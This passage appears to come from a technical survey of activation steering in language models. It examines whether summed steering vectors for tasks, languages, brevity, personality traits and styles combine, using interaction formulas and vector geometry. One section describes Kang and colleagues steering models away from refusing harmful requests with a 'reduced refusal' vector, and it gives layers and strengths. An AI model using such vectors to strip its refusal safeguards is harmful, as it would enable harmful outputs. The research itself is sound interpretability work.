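If a model can't do a compound task anyway, the failure of a summed task vector on that task isn't evidence against adding vectors. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models fail at compound tasks when they can do each step, using 18 tasks and ten worked examples per prompt. When the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters got every step right separately, it still got the compound wrong 20 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The rate was 18 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, which can write out its reasoning before answering, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o.

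They also looked for the intermediate answer inside the 3-billion-parameter model by applying the model's final step to the activations at every layer. When the task was to give the Spanish antonym of a word, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish one did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. The model answered directly like this most often on tasks where adding one fixed offset to the question's word vector came fairly close to the answer's word vector.

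This could limit what a sum of task vectors can do. If the model gets from a film to a year in one step, there may be no point at which the result of a "director of" vector could become the input to a "year of birth" vector. The sum might still work by making the model take a route it doesn't normally use, but Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't add vectors, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it would.

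The kind of compound matters as well as the model's size. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, showed models examples of two simple tasks and then asked for both at once. The models often succeeded when the tasks applied to different parts of the input. Llama 2 70B, for example, turned inputs such as "684 cat" into "685 CAT" 97 percent of the time. It succeeded only 37 percent of the time when both tasks applied to the same words, such as capitalizing two words and swapping them, but reached 100 percent when the examples showed the compound task itself. The order of the steps can't explain the failures, since capitalizing and swapping give the same result in either order.

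In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used similar tasks and included a few examples of the compound task in the prompt. Adding more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models less accurate. As the number of examples of each simple task grew from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 7.5 points. The models often did only one of the two tasks. With more examples of finding opposites, they were more likely to give the opposites without swapping them. This resembles the mixtures that Xiong and colleagues found, but it happened without any added vectors.

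Liu and colleagues then wrote every example as a series of numbered steps, with question marks for any steps a simple task left out. An example of swapping had question marks in step 1 and the swap in steps 2 and 3. This format raised average accuracy over the ordinary prompts in 11 of 12 models, from 71 to 88 percent in the larger Mistral model. The step numbers mark where each skill belongs in the sequence, information that a plain sum of two task vectors does not contain.

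## When does a sum of behavior vectors produce both behaviors?

Behaviors such as answering briefly and answering in French should be easier to combine than a sequence of tasks, because neither has to come before the other. Kang and colleagues had some success with such combinations, though their scores don't measure how often both behaviors appeared in the same answer.

### Language, brevity and refusal in four models

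Kang and colleagues steered two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models toward nine languages, toward brevity, and away from refusing harmful requests. They derived the refusal vector by comparing activations on 260 harmful and 260 harmless requests. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined vectors at the best or nearly best settings.

| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
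|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | layer 6, strength 4 | layer 16, strength 4 | layer 10, strength 40 | layer 12, strength 80 |
| Reduced refusal | layer 14, strength 6 | layer 36, strength 8 | layer 22, strength 80 | layer 28, strength 80 |
| Brevity | layer 14, strength 6 | layer 36, strength 8 | layer 22, strength 60 | layer 28, strength 80 |

The language vector is always added at an earlier layer than the refusal and brevity vectors. Several layers process the first vector before the second is added, so the pairs that include language are not sums of two vectors at one point. Only the three-way combination contains such a sum, because the refusal and brevity vectors share a layer.

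The language score is the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target language with at least 95 percent confidence. The brevity score is the fraction by which the answer shrank. A safety classifier scored how far the model complied with harmful requests, and a judge model scored relevance and coherence. Kang and colleagues averaged each score over the answers and took the harmonic mean of the averages, which stays close to the lowest one. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

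The combined vectors were compared with instructions such as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." Combining the language and reduced-refusal vectors scored higher than the instructions on average in all four models, by the largest margin in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Combining the language and brevity vectors generally scored lower than the instructions, and the smallest Llama did worst. Combining all three vectors scored higher than the instructions in every model, but the results varied more across languages than they did for either pair.

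Whether a combination outperforms prompting also depends on how well prompting works. The models often kept refusing when the prompt told them not to, whereas a request for brevity is easy to follow. So a refusal vector that works well alone could outperform prompting even if the language vector weakened its effect. The three-way combination has the same advantage because it includes the refusal vector.

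Because each score is averaged separately, the result also doesn't depend on whether the behaviors occur in the same answer. If half of the answers are in German at full length, the other half are in English at a fifth of the length, and all are coherent, the scores are 0.5 for language, 0.4 for brevity and 1 for relevance. Their harmonic mean is 0.55. It would be the same if half of the answers were in German at a fifth of the length and the rest were in English at full length.

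Two other choices make the results harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues cut off answers at 64 tokens when they combined language with reduced refusal, so a model that became incoherent later would not have lost points. For the three-way combination, they measured every model's brevity against answers from the smallest Llama with the language and refusal vectors active. A model that normally writes less than that Llama would get a brevity score even if its brevity vector did nothing.

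The study therefore uses only averages to test whether both behaviors appear, which is the weakest of the four claims about adding. It can't show whether the scores add, because Kang and colleagues didn't compute an interaction, and the harmonic mean for a pair includes a score that the mean for a single vector leaves out.

### Earlier combinations

In earlier work, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had little success with sums of several vectors, while others reported at least partial success.

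Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors for instructions such as "use only lowercase letters." With no instruction in the prompt, adding a single vector raised compliance with format requirements from about 10 to about 30 percent across four models. They set the strength separately for each activation, adding just enough to bring its component along the vector up to the average for prompts that contained the instruction, which limits overshooting. They also report steering format and length together. Kang and colleagues describe this as a side experiment on one model with few prompts, in which the two vectors were added at different layers.

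Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, combined language with safety or formality in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They added vectors to the output of every attention head in every layer. They tested single vectors with several schedules for varying the strength, and also with a constant strength, as Sheng Liu and colleagues had done with "in-context vectors" in 2023. The best strength depended on the property. Language steering stayed fairly fluent at high strengths if the strength declined during the answer, but even weak steering toward formal or informal text made the output less fluent. At a constant strength of 4, the Italian vector produced nonsense made entirely of Italian words, which a language classifier could still count as a success. For combinations, they therefore adjusted each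 vector's strength at every token, and they report strong effects on all the chosen properties with little loss of fluency. This is evidence that a sum can produce both behaviors when the strengths are carefully adjusted, but not that it does so at fixed strengths.

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained each vector to make answers with a behavior more likely and answers with its opposite less likely. Kang and colleagues describe their sum of wealth-seeking and power-seeking vectors at a single layer as partly successful. The two behaviors are closely related, so one vector alone might produce some of both.

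All three are evidence that both behaviors can appear, not that their scores add.

### Personality traits that nearly add

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report all four conditions of the two-by-two design for one pair of vectors in *PERSONA*. They built difference-in-means vectors for ten personality traits in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" at strength 1 and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers from 0 to 100. They also rated carelessness, because the nervous vector has some effect on it.

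| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The interactions, calculated with the earlier formula, are tiny compared with the main effects of 25.1 and 32.6 points. In a similar experiment by Feng and colleagues, repeated runs gave each score a margin of error of about 1 to 1.6 points. If the scores here vary similarly, the interaction's margin would be about 2 to 3 points. Even a three-point interaction would be small compared with the main effects, so this is good evidence that the scores nearly add for this pair.

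It is also an easy case because each vector changed the other's trait by only 0.2 points, so the sum only had to preserve each vector's effect on its own trait. When one effect is zero, adding on any scale gives the same prediction, so the result is little evidence of whether two substantial effects on the same score would add. Carelessness is the only score that both vectors raised, by 0.7 and 7.7 points. Adding those effects in points predicts 11.2, which matches the observed score, but adding them in log-odds predicts 12.9, which is also within the likely error. Feng and colleagues chose this pair because the two vectors were nearly orthogonal. They did not score the answers for coherence.

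Another pair from the same study looks less additive. Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. The outgoing score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, which they present as evidence that the traits are independent. However, they also tested the compassionate vector alone, and comparing the two sets of results shows how the vectors interact in their effect on compassion.

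| Strength of compassionate vector | Compassion score without outgoing vector | Compassion score with outgoing vector | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | +13.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | – |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | +1.1 |

At positive strengths, the effects appear to add, but the score starts at 90.8 out of 100 and has little room to rise. At −1, the compassionate vector lowers the score by 19.0 points alone but by only 5.7 points when the outgoing vector is active. Adding the effects predicts a score of 72.0, or 72.3 if they are added in log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. The two columns come from separate tests, and differences between them, such as the score's label ("compassionate" in one and "agreeableness" in the other), could explain some of the gap. The tests agree where they overlap, with both giving an outgoing score of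 85.0 for the outgoing vector alone.

Feng and colleagues also gave the steered model a personality questionnaire rewritten as everyday situations. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These changes are measured against the unsteered model, so they show that both traits can change in the intended directions, but not that the effects add.

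### When every answer has to show both behaviors

The least favorable result comes from a baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different method. The study used 15 behaviors that a program can check, such as answering in French, using 10 to 50 words, or writing in lowercase. An answer succeeded only if it met every requirement, so this directly tests whether both behaviors appear together. For the baseline, the researchers made difference-in-means vectors for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and added them all at layer 10, each at strength 3.

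| Combination | Summed vectors (%) | Instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, main set | 1.6 | 90.7 |
| Pairs, held-out set | 0.5 | 71.8 |
| Triples, main set | 0.6 | 83.7 |
| Triples, held-out set | 0.1 | 54.0 |

The behaviors in the held-out combinations were mostly compatible, since the model could usually satisfy two requirements when asked in words. Some did conflict, such as German and title case, because German capitalizes all nouns. The summed vectors rarely produced both behaviors, and when they did, the answers were poor. A judge model gave these answers an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for answers that followed instructions.

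Meeting both requirements in only 1.6 percent of answers doesn't show that adding the vectors caused the failure. Radevski and colleagues chose the strength by testing single behaviors on a small set of examples, but they report no scores for the vectors alone. If each vector worked in 30 percent of answers, roughly what Stolfo and colleagues found for format, and the two successes were independent, 9 percent of answers would meet both requirements. The 1.6 percent rate is well below that, but Stolfo and colleagues tested different models and behaviors, and the single vectors here may have worked much less often than 30 percent.

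Radevski and colleagues may also have used too high a strength for adding vectors. For each behavior, they moved the activation by three times the average difference between examples with and without that behavior. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, adding two moves the activation by 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 times that difference, and adding three moves it by 5.2 times. Feng and colleagues used strength 1 for each trait, so adding two vectors would move the activation by only 1.4 times the difference under the same assumptions.

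### Three writing styles

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of steering vector on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. The study tested every combination of the styles in three models, with 100 answers each, and used trained classifiers to detect each style. A style's score is the percentage of answers that show it, pooled over the four conditions that call for it: the style alone, with each of the other two, and with both.

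| Vectors | Analogies (%) | Bullet points (%) | Sophisticated language (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |
| First-order, plain sum | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| First-order, with extra vectors for combinations | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |

The first-order vectors, which come from versions of the model fine-tuned for each style, did better than difference-in-means vectors. A poor result for one kind of vector therefore doesn't rule out adding vectors in general. The models could combine these styles, since merging the fine-tuned weights directly gave an average of about 78 percent.

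However, the pooled scores can't show whether a sum failed because the vectors don't combine or because one of them was weak to begin with. For analogies, the difference-in-means vector scored 2.1 percent across four conditions of equal size. Even if every success came when it was used alone, it would have worked in only 8.4 percent of the answers in that condition, so its failure in sums isn't evidence against adding vectors. The scores also don't show whether two styles appeared in the same answer, because Kunda and colleagues counted each style separately.

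The last two rows of the table give some indirect evidence of interactions. The extra vectors are active only when at least two styles are, so they should leave the single-style conditions unchanged. If so, the average gain of 3.8 points comes entirely from the other three conditions, where the gain is about 5 points. The same calculation for the Qwen model gives a gain of about 12 points for the combinations. So a correction specific to the combination could improve on the plain sum, although it may work partly by making the overall push larger.

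### What the successes have in common

The favorable results could be due to behaviors that affect different aspects of the text, moderate steering strengths, or lenient scoring. The studies differ in all three respects and in others.

| Study | Behaviors | Where the vectors are added | Same answer must show both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Language with reduced refusal or brevity | Language earlier than the other | No | Mixed compared with prompting |
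| Feng and colleagues | Inventive and nervous | One layer | No | Scores nearly add |
| Radevski and colleagues | Language, length, capitalization | One layer | Yes | Almost always fails |
| Kunda and colleagues | Three writing styles | One layer | No | Depends on the vectors |

Two behaviors can fail to combine even when they affect different aspects of the text. Radevski and colleagues also combined language with length and capitalization, and the sums failed almost completely. Affecting different aspects may still help, but testing that would require comparing related and unrelated behaviors in the same model, using vectors that work equally well alone.

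Lenient scoring probably explains part of the difference. Unlike Radevski and colleagues, Kang and colleagues could give a good score when the behaviors appeared in separate answers. But strict scoring doesn't make an answer worse, so it can't explain why the answers that passed averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality.

Excessive strength more plausibly explains those broken answers, and it fits the Italian nonsense that Scalena and colleagues saw at strength 4. The comparison is uncertain because Radevski and colleagues also used a different model, different behaviors and an early layer. To isolate the effect of strength, a researcher could lower both strengths together for one of their pairs and count the answers that meet both requirements. Repeating this with the vectors at separate layers would show whether the choice of layers matters too.

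In three of the four models Kang and colleagues tested, the refusal and brevity vectors were added at the same layer and strength, yet only the refusal vector beat prompting when combined with a language vector. Layer and strength therefore can't explain the difference. The weaker prompts for refusal could explain it, as could the brevity score, since the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Kang and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the brevity vector is slightly more aligned with the language vectors in late layers, while the refusal vector is almost orthogonal to them.

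## When does the geometry of the directions allow them to be summed?

Kang and colleagues' explanation is about the angle between two vectors. A more basic requirement is that adding both vectors must move the activation to where the model represents text with both behaviors. Researchers can check this using four average activations.

### A condition on four averages

Let μ_0 be the average activation on examples with neither behavior, μ_A and μ_B the averages on examples with only one, and μ_AB the average on examples with both. Difference in means gives the vectors μ_A − μ_0 for A, μ_B − μ_0 for B and μ_AB − μ_0 for the compound. The compound's vector equals the sum of the other two exactly when

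μ_AB − μ_A − μ_B + μ_0 = 0.

This is the interaction formula with average activations in place of scores. It rearranges to μ_AB − μ_B = μ_A − μ_0, so behavior A shifts the average activation by the same vector whether or not B is present.

The two invented cases below use the brevity vector (0, 1, 2) and the French vector (1, 2, −1) from the earlier examples and differ only in the last row.

| Examples | Condition met | Condition not met |
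|---|---|---|
| Long, English | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Short, English | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Long, French | (3, 3, −1) | (3, 3, −1) |
| Short, French | (3, 4, 1) | (3, 3, 0) |

In the first case, the compound's vector is (3, 4, 1) − (2, 1, 0) = (1, 3, 1), the same as the sum. In the second, it is (1, 2, 0), so adding the sum overshoots by (0, 1, 1). This happens because shortening a French answer shifts the average by only (0, 0, 1), while shortening an English one shifts it by (0, 1, 2). A researcher who computes the brevity vector from English prompts alone can't detect the difference.

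Missing the condition slightly may do no harm, since an activation near μ_AB can produce the same text.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports what amounts to a large test of this condition, with the day of the week as one factor and the preceding text as the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle. The researchers took 16-token web page excerpts ending in the name of a day, and made six more versions of each by swapping in the other days. Activations for the same day varied a lot between excerpts, and were typically 0.65 times the circle's radius away from that day's average. Most of this variation came from excerpts shifting all seven days together. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the typical distance to 0.23 times the radius.

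The remainder after that subtraction is the interaction between day and text. Measured in squared distance, it is about an eighth of the original variation (0.05 out of 0.42), so the two factors nearly add. However, the name of a day is much simpler to represent than a behavior that runs through a whole answer.

### When both vectors contain the same ingredient

Difference in means picks up everything that differs between two sets of examples, including things the researcher didn't intend. Suppose the brief and the French examples both come from prompts with an extra instruction at the end, and the neutral examples have none. Both vectors then contain a component s for "there is an instruction," plus a specific part, a or b. Their sum is

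(s + a) + (s + b) = 2s + a + b.

If prompts with two instructions contain about the same amount of s as prompts with one, the compound's vector is s + a + b, but the sum is 2s + a + b. For example, if s = (0, 0, 3), a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), the compound's vector is (2, 1, 3) and the sum is (2, 1, 6).

Subtracting s once from the sum fixes this. Averaging the vectors for many unrelated behaviors would give a rough estimate of s, because the parts specific to each behavior would partly cancel. Changing the strength of the whole sum does not fix it. For example, halving the sum gives (1, 0.5, 3), which has the right amount of s but only half of each behavior.

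Shared components are easy to find in real vectors. Kang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their language vectors, each of which compares a language with English. In early layers, the similarity between two vectors ranged from about 0.6 to 1, probably because the vectors share a component for "not English." The similarity fell toward the later layers.

### Rebuilding joint directions from their parts

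Zai and colleagues tested a weaker version of the condition on personality traits. They had three models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire as each one. The answers scored each character on eight traits from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. A trait's vector was the average activation of the ten highest-scoring characters minus that of the ten lowest. For each pair of traits A and B, with vectors v_A and v_B, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and computed a joint vector in the same way. They then found the weights x and y that bring x·v_A + y·v_B closest to the joint vector.

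They scaled the joint vector to length 1 and measured the residual, which is the length of the part that the weighted sum misses. A residual of 0 means the joint vector lies in the plane of its two parts, and a residual of 1 means it is perpendicular to that plane. One minus the squared residual is the share of the joint vector's squared length that lies in the plane. The table gives averages over 12 pairs of traits.

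| Model | Residual, own parts | Share explained (%) | Residual, unrelated traits | Share explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 86 | 0.77 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 88 | 0.77 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 96 | 0.38 | 86 |

Random vectors explained none of a joint vector (a residual of 1.00), while vectors for unrelated traits explained 41 percent, which is another sign that trait vectors share a component. In Llama and Qwen, a joint vector's own parts explain much more than 41 percent, and far more than the roughly 20 percent that a structure's ingredients explained in Gangloff's similar test on mathematics. In Gemma, almost any two trait vectors explain most of a joint vector. For half of Gemma's pairs, one of the two weights was 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was close to a single trait's vector.

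This test is easier to pass than a test of the plain sum because the weights can be chosen to fit. For checking logic and exploring possibilities in Llama, the best weights were 0.93 and 0.25. If the two trait vectors also had length 1, the plain sum would have a cosine similarity of about 0.77 with the joint vector, compared with 0.93 for the best weighted sum.

Two features of the design affect the residual in opposite ways. Characters who score highest on the sum of two traits may also be among the highest on one of them. The joint vector and its parts would then partly come from the same answers, which lowers the residual. Averages over ten characters are also noisy, and noise raises the residual even if the true vectors add exactly. In Llama, steering with the joint vector for checking logic and exploring possibilities changed the scores for both traits. But Zai and colleagues didn't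 steer with the fitted sums, so nobody knows whether a sum that explains 86 percent of a joint vector would reproduce its effect.

### What a cosine of zero means

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) precisely defines what it means for a concept to be a direction. It also shows that whether two directions are orthogonal depends on how we choose to measure angles. This choice matters for summing vectors because it seems natural to expect that orthogonal vectors won't disturb each other.

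Park and colleagues' definitions cover the model's last step, where each token's score is the dot product of the activation h and that token's row w in the output matrix. A concept can appear as a direction among the token rows, such as the difference between the rows for "queen" and "king," or as a direction among activations. They proved that directions among token rows are connected to linear probes, which read a concept from an activation, and that directions among activations are connected to steering.

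Under a strict definition, a direction in activation space represents a concept only if it meets several requirements. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates one of them: moving any activation along the concept's direction must leave the probabilities of other, independent concepts unchanged. If vectors u and v meet this requirement for two independent concepts, adding both produces the full effect of each. Adding v doesn't change the probability of u's concept from any starting activation, including h + u, so u keeps its full effect, and the same reasoning applies to v. Since this follows from the definition, experiments need to test whether real steering vectors meet the definition.

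One argument for measuring angles differently is that the model's next-token probabilities depend on an activation h and the token rows w only through the dot products h · w. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix M and every token row by the inverse of M's transpose, the dot products and probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change. For example, if M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the perpendicular activation directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

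| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector u | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector v | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A token's row w | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Effect of u on the token's score | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of v on the token's score | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of u + v on the token's score | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity of u and v | 0 | 0.71 |

The same two vectors are orthogonal in one description of the model and far from orthogonal in the other, but their effects add in both. So ordinary cosine similarity can't determine whether vectors' effects add at the last step.

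Park and colleagues remove this ambiguity by choosing a generalized dot product, the causal inner product, that is zero for any two concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. They estimate it for two directions a and b among the token rows as aᵀ C⁻¹ b, where C is the covariance matrix of the rows. This rescales the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction. They tested this on Llama 2 with word pairs from an analogy dataset and found that the differences between paired words were more parallel when the pairs shared a concept than when the pairs were random.

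Their evidence for orthogonality is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This is expected, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal once the rows vary equally in every dimension.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. If applying any invertible matrix gives an equivalent representation, sums of directions keep their meaning but cosines between them don't. If only rotations give an equivalent representation, both sums and cosines keep their meaning. Steering usually happens at a middle layer, which lies between these cases. The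 next normalization layer divides by the activation's Euclidean length, so not every invertible matrix leaves the model's behavior unchanged there.

### Crosstalk and superposition

Ordinary cosines are still the usual measure of overlap, and they give a simple estimate of how much two vectors should interfere with each other. Superposition (more concept directions than dimensions) makes some overlap unavoidable, but the amount that arises by chance is small. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. Two random directions typically overlap by the same amount, which in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. If a hundred other concepts are active at once, their overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves noise of about √100/64 ≈ 0.16.

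Adding two vectors introduces only one new chance overlap, which would change the amount of A by 1.6 percent. That is too small to disrupt the sum, though noise of 0.16 might matter in a model that represents a hundred concepts at once.

Training can produce much larger overlaps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks with more features to store than dimensions. Features that tend to occur together sometimes merged into one, and features that usually exclude each other tended to share the same small group of dimensions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to store which words appear in pieces of internet text. Correlations between words produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements. The usual theory of superposition, which was developed for unrelated features, doesn't explain these patterns.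 So the vectors for behaviors that often or rarely appear together in text may well overlap substantially.

The sum of two unit vectors with cosine similarity c has a projection of 1 + c onto each vector and a length of √(2 + 2c).

| Cosine similarity | Amount of A in the sum | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

If unit vectors A and B have a cosine of −0.6, adding B at the same strength as A cancels 60 percent of A. Raising both strengths to 2.5 restores a full unit along each direction, but the activation then moves by 2.24, compared with 1.41 if the vectors were orthogonal, which makes incoherent text more likely.

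This cancellation is not an interaction. Suppose a score depends only on the amount of A, and the vector for A raises it by 1 while the vector for B lowers it by 0.6. Adding both vectors raises the score by 0.4, which is the sum of their separate effects. Overlap between the vectors can therefore keep a behavior from appearing even when their effects on the score add exactly.

The calculation also assumes that the later layers detect A along the same direction that the researcher adds, but they may not. Suppose the vector for A is (1, 0) and the vector for B is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. If the later layers detect A by taking the dot product with (1, 0.75), the vector for A gives 1 and the vector for B gives −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, so adding B doesn't cancel any of A.

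Crowding might also make the vectors themselves less accurate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this with artificial activations whose true direction they knew. Each activation combined the target direction with 20 to 120 others, from a set with up to 100 times as many directions as dimensions. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 400 pairs of examples and measured how clearly the positive and negative examples separated. In six real models, this measure correlated with how strongly a vector steers (0.69 to 0.82).

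Bhattarai and Alhanai found that, over 6,000 artificial runs, separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active directions, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two directions. For a single vector, estimating the direction well therefore seems to matter more than how many directions are active or how much they overlap. However, the largest overlap in these tests was only 0.24, and they didn't add two vectors.

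Estimation errors accumulate when vectors are added. If a computed vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction, adding enough of it to move the activation one unit along that direction also moves it 1.02 units in irrelevant directions. Adding two such vectors with independent errors moves it 1.44 units in irrelevant directions, about as far as it moves along the two true directions combined.

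### Does orthogonality predict success?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may have to be nearly orthogonal to combine well, partly because their brevity and language vectors were slightly similar in late layers and did worse together than prompting. That similarity was stronger for languages whose text takes more tokens, so it may reflect length rather than a shared behavior. They also found that in the larger Qwen model, adding the reduced-refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors were most similar to it in late layers.

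Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It covers only a narrow range of small cosines, so it can't show what happens at 0.6 or −0.6. They also computed each cosine between two vectors from the same layer, but in the experiments they added the language vector at an early layer and the other vector at a middle one. The cosines that matched the failures were from late layers.

Ong and colleagues studied a related question with far more data. They used their scores for side effects among 67 behaviors to test whether the cosine similarity between two steering vectors predicts the effect of one vector on the other's behavior. They fitted the relationship repeatedly, leaving out one behavior each time, and measured how much of the variation it explained for that behavior.

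| Model | Ordinary cosine (%) | Cosine after whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | about 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | up to 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | about 17 |

Whitening stretches the space so that activations vary about equally in every direction. It resembles the correction by Park and colleagues, but uses the spread of activations rather than of token rows. Whitening helped in both Gemma models and slightly hurt in Qwen. Removing the component that all the steering vectors share also helped in the larger Gemma model, but doing this after whitening left at most about 3 percent in any model. A researcher would therefore have to measure the side effects before knowing which version of cosine predicts them.

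Any cosine similarity is also limited because it is the same for A and B as for B and A. Among pairs of behaviors where A had a significant effect on B and B on A, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. No symmetric measure can get both signs right for such a pair.

This pattern can arise when the direction that adds a behavior differs from the direction that later layers use to detect it. Suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the later layers detect A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Adding A then raises B by 0.5, and adding B lowers A by 0.5, even though the vectors are orthogonal. Ong and colleagues used the same idea to predict such effects. From ordinary text, they learned how to detect each behavior at a later layer and fitted a matrix that estimates what an added vector becomes by that layer. Among the 10 percent of effects they predicted to be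 largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

These results don't refute the conjecture outright. Ong and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, so they measured side effects, not whether two vectors combine. If most of their vectors were nearly orthogonal, the cosines would also have varied little, making any relationship with side effects harder to detect. But a small cosine clearly doesn't guarantee that adding B will leave A unchanged.

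Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made vectors for the Big Five personality traits. These vectors overlapped considerably, and the researchers then adjusted all five together until they were exactly orthogonal. They steered toward and away from each trait, and a judge model rated interview answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference in ratings between steering toward a trait and steering away from it, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The largest possible difference is 4.

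| Vector | Own trait, original | Largest effect on another trait, original | Own trait, orthogonal | Largest effect on another trait, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
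| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors orthogonal hardly reduced the side effects. Fluency was also lower than in an earlier study by the same group that used the original vectors. For example, steering toward extraversion gave a fluency score of 3.8, compared with 4.9 in the earlier study.

The adjustment was modest, however. The orthogonal vectors kept 83 to 94 percent of the original signal by the researchers' measure, so it isn't surprising that they had similar effects. The steering was also strong enough for scores to span most of the scale. Feng and colleagues steered more gently, and their "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, which correspond roughly to openness and neuroticism, barely affected each other's trait. The two studies used different models and judges, but the contrast suggests that large side effects may depend on the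 steering strength as well as the angle between the vectors.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that, in three model families, vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs personality types were nearly orthogonal, while vectors for a less systematic list of traits were substantially correlated. Removing the remaining overlap had a negligible effect on behavior. Bhandari and colleagues also found that removing overlap changes little, though they reported a different amount of overlap among the Big Five vectors.

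### Curved representations

All these calculations treat a concept as a straight line, but models don't represent every concept that way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward in days and months.

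Adding the vectors for two values of a circular concept, such as days of the week, doesn't give a vector that represents both. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the vectors from the center to Monday and Tuesday are 51 degrees apart, and their sum has length 1.80 and points halfway between them. The vectors for Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart and nearly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.45.

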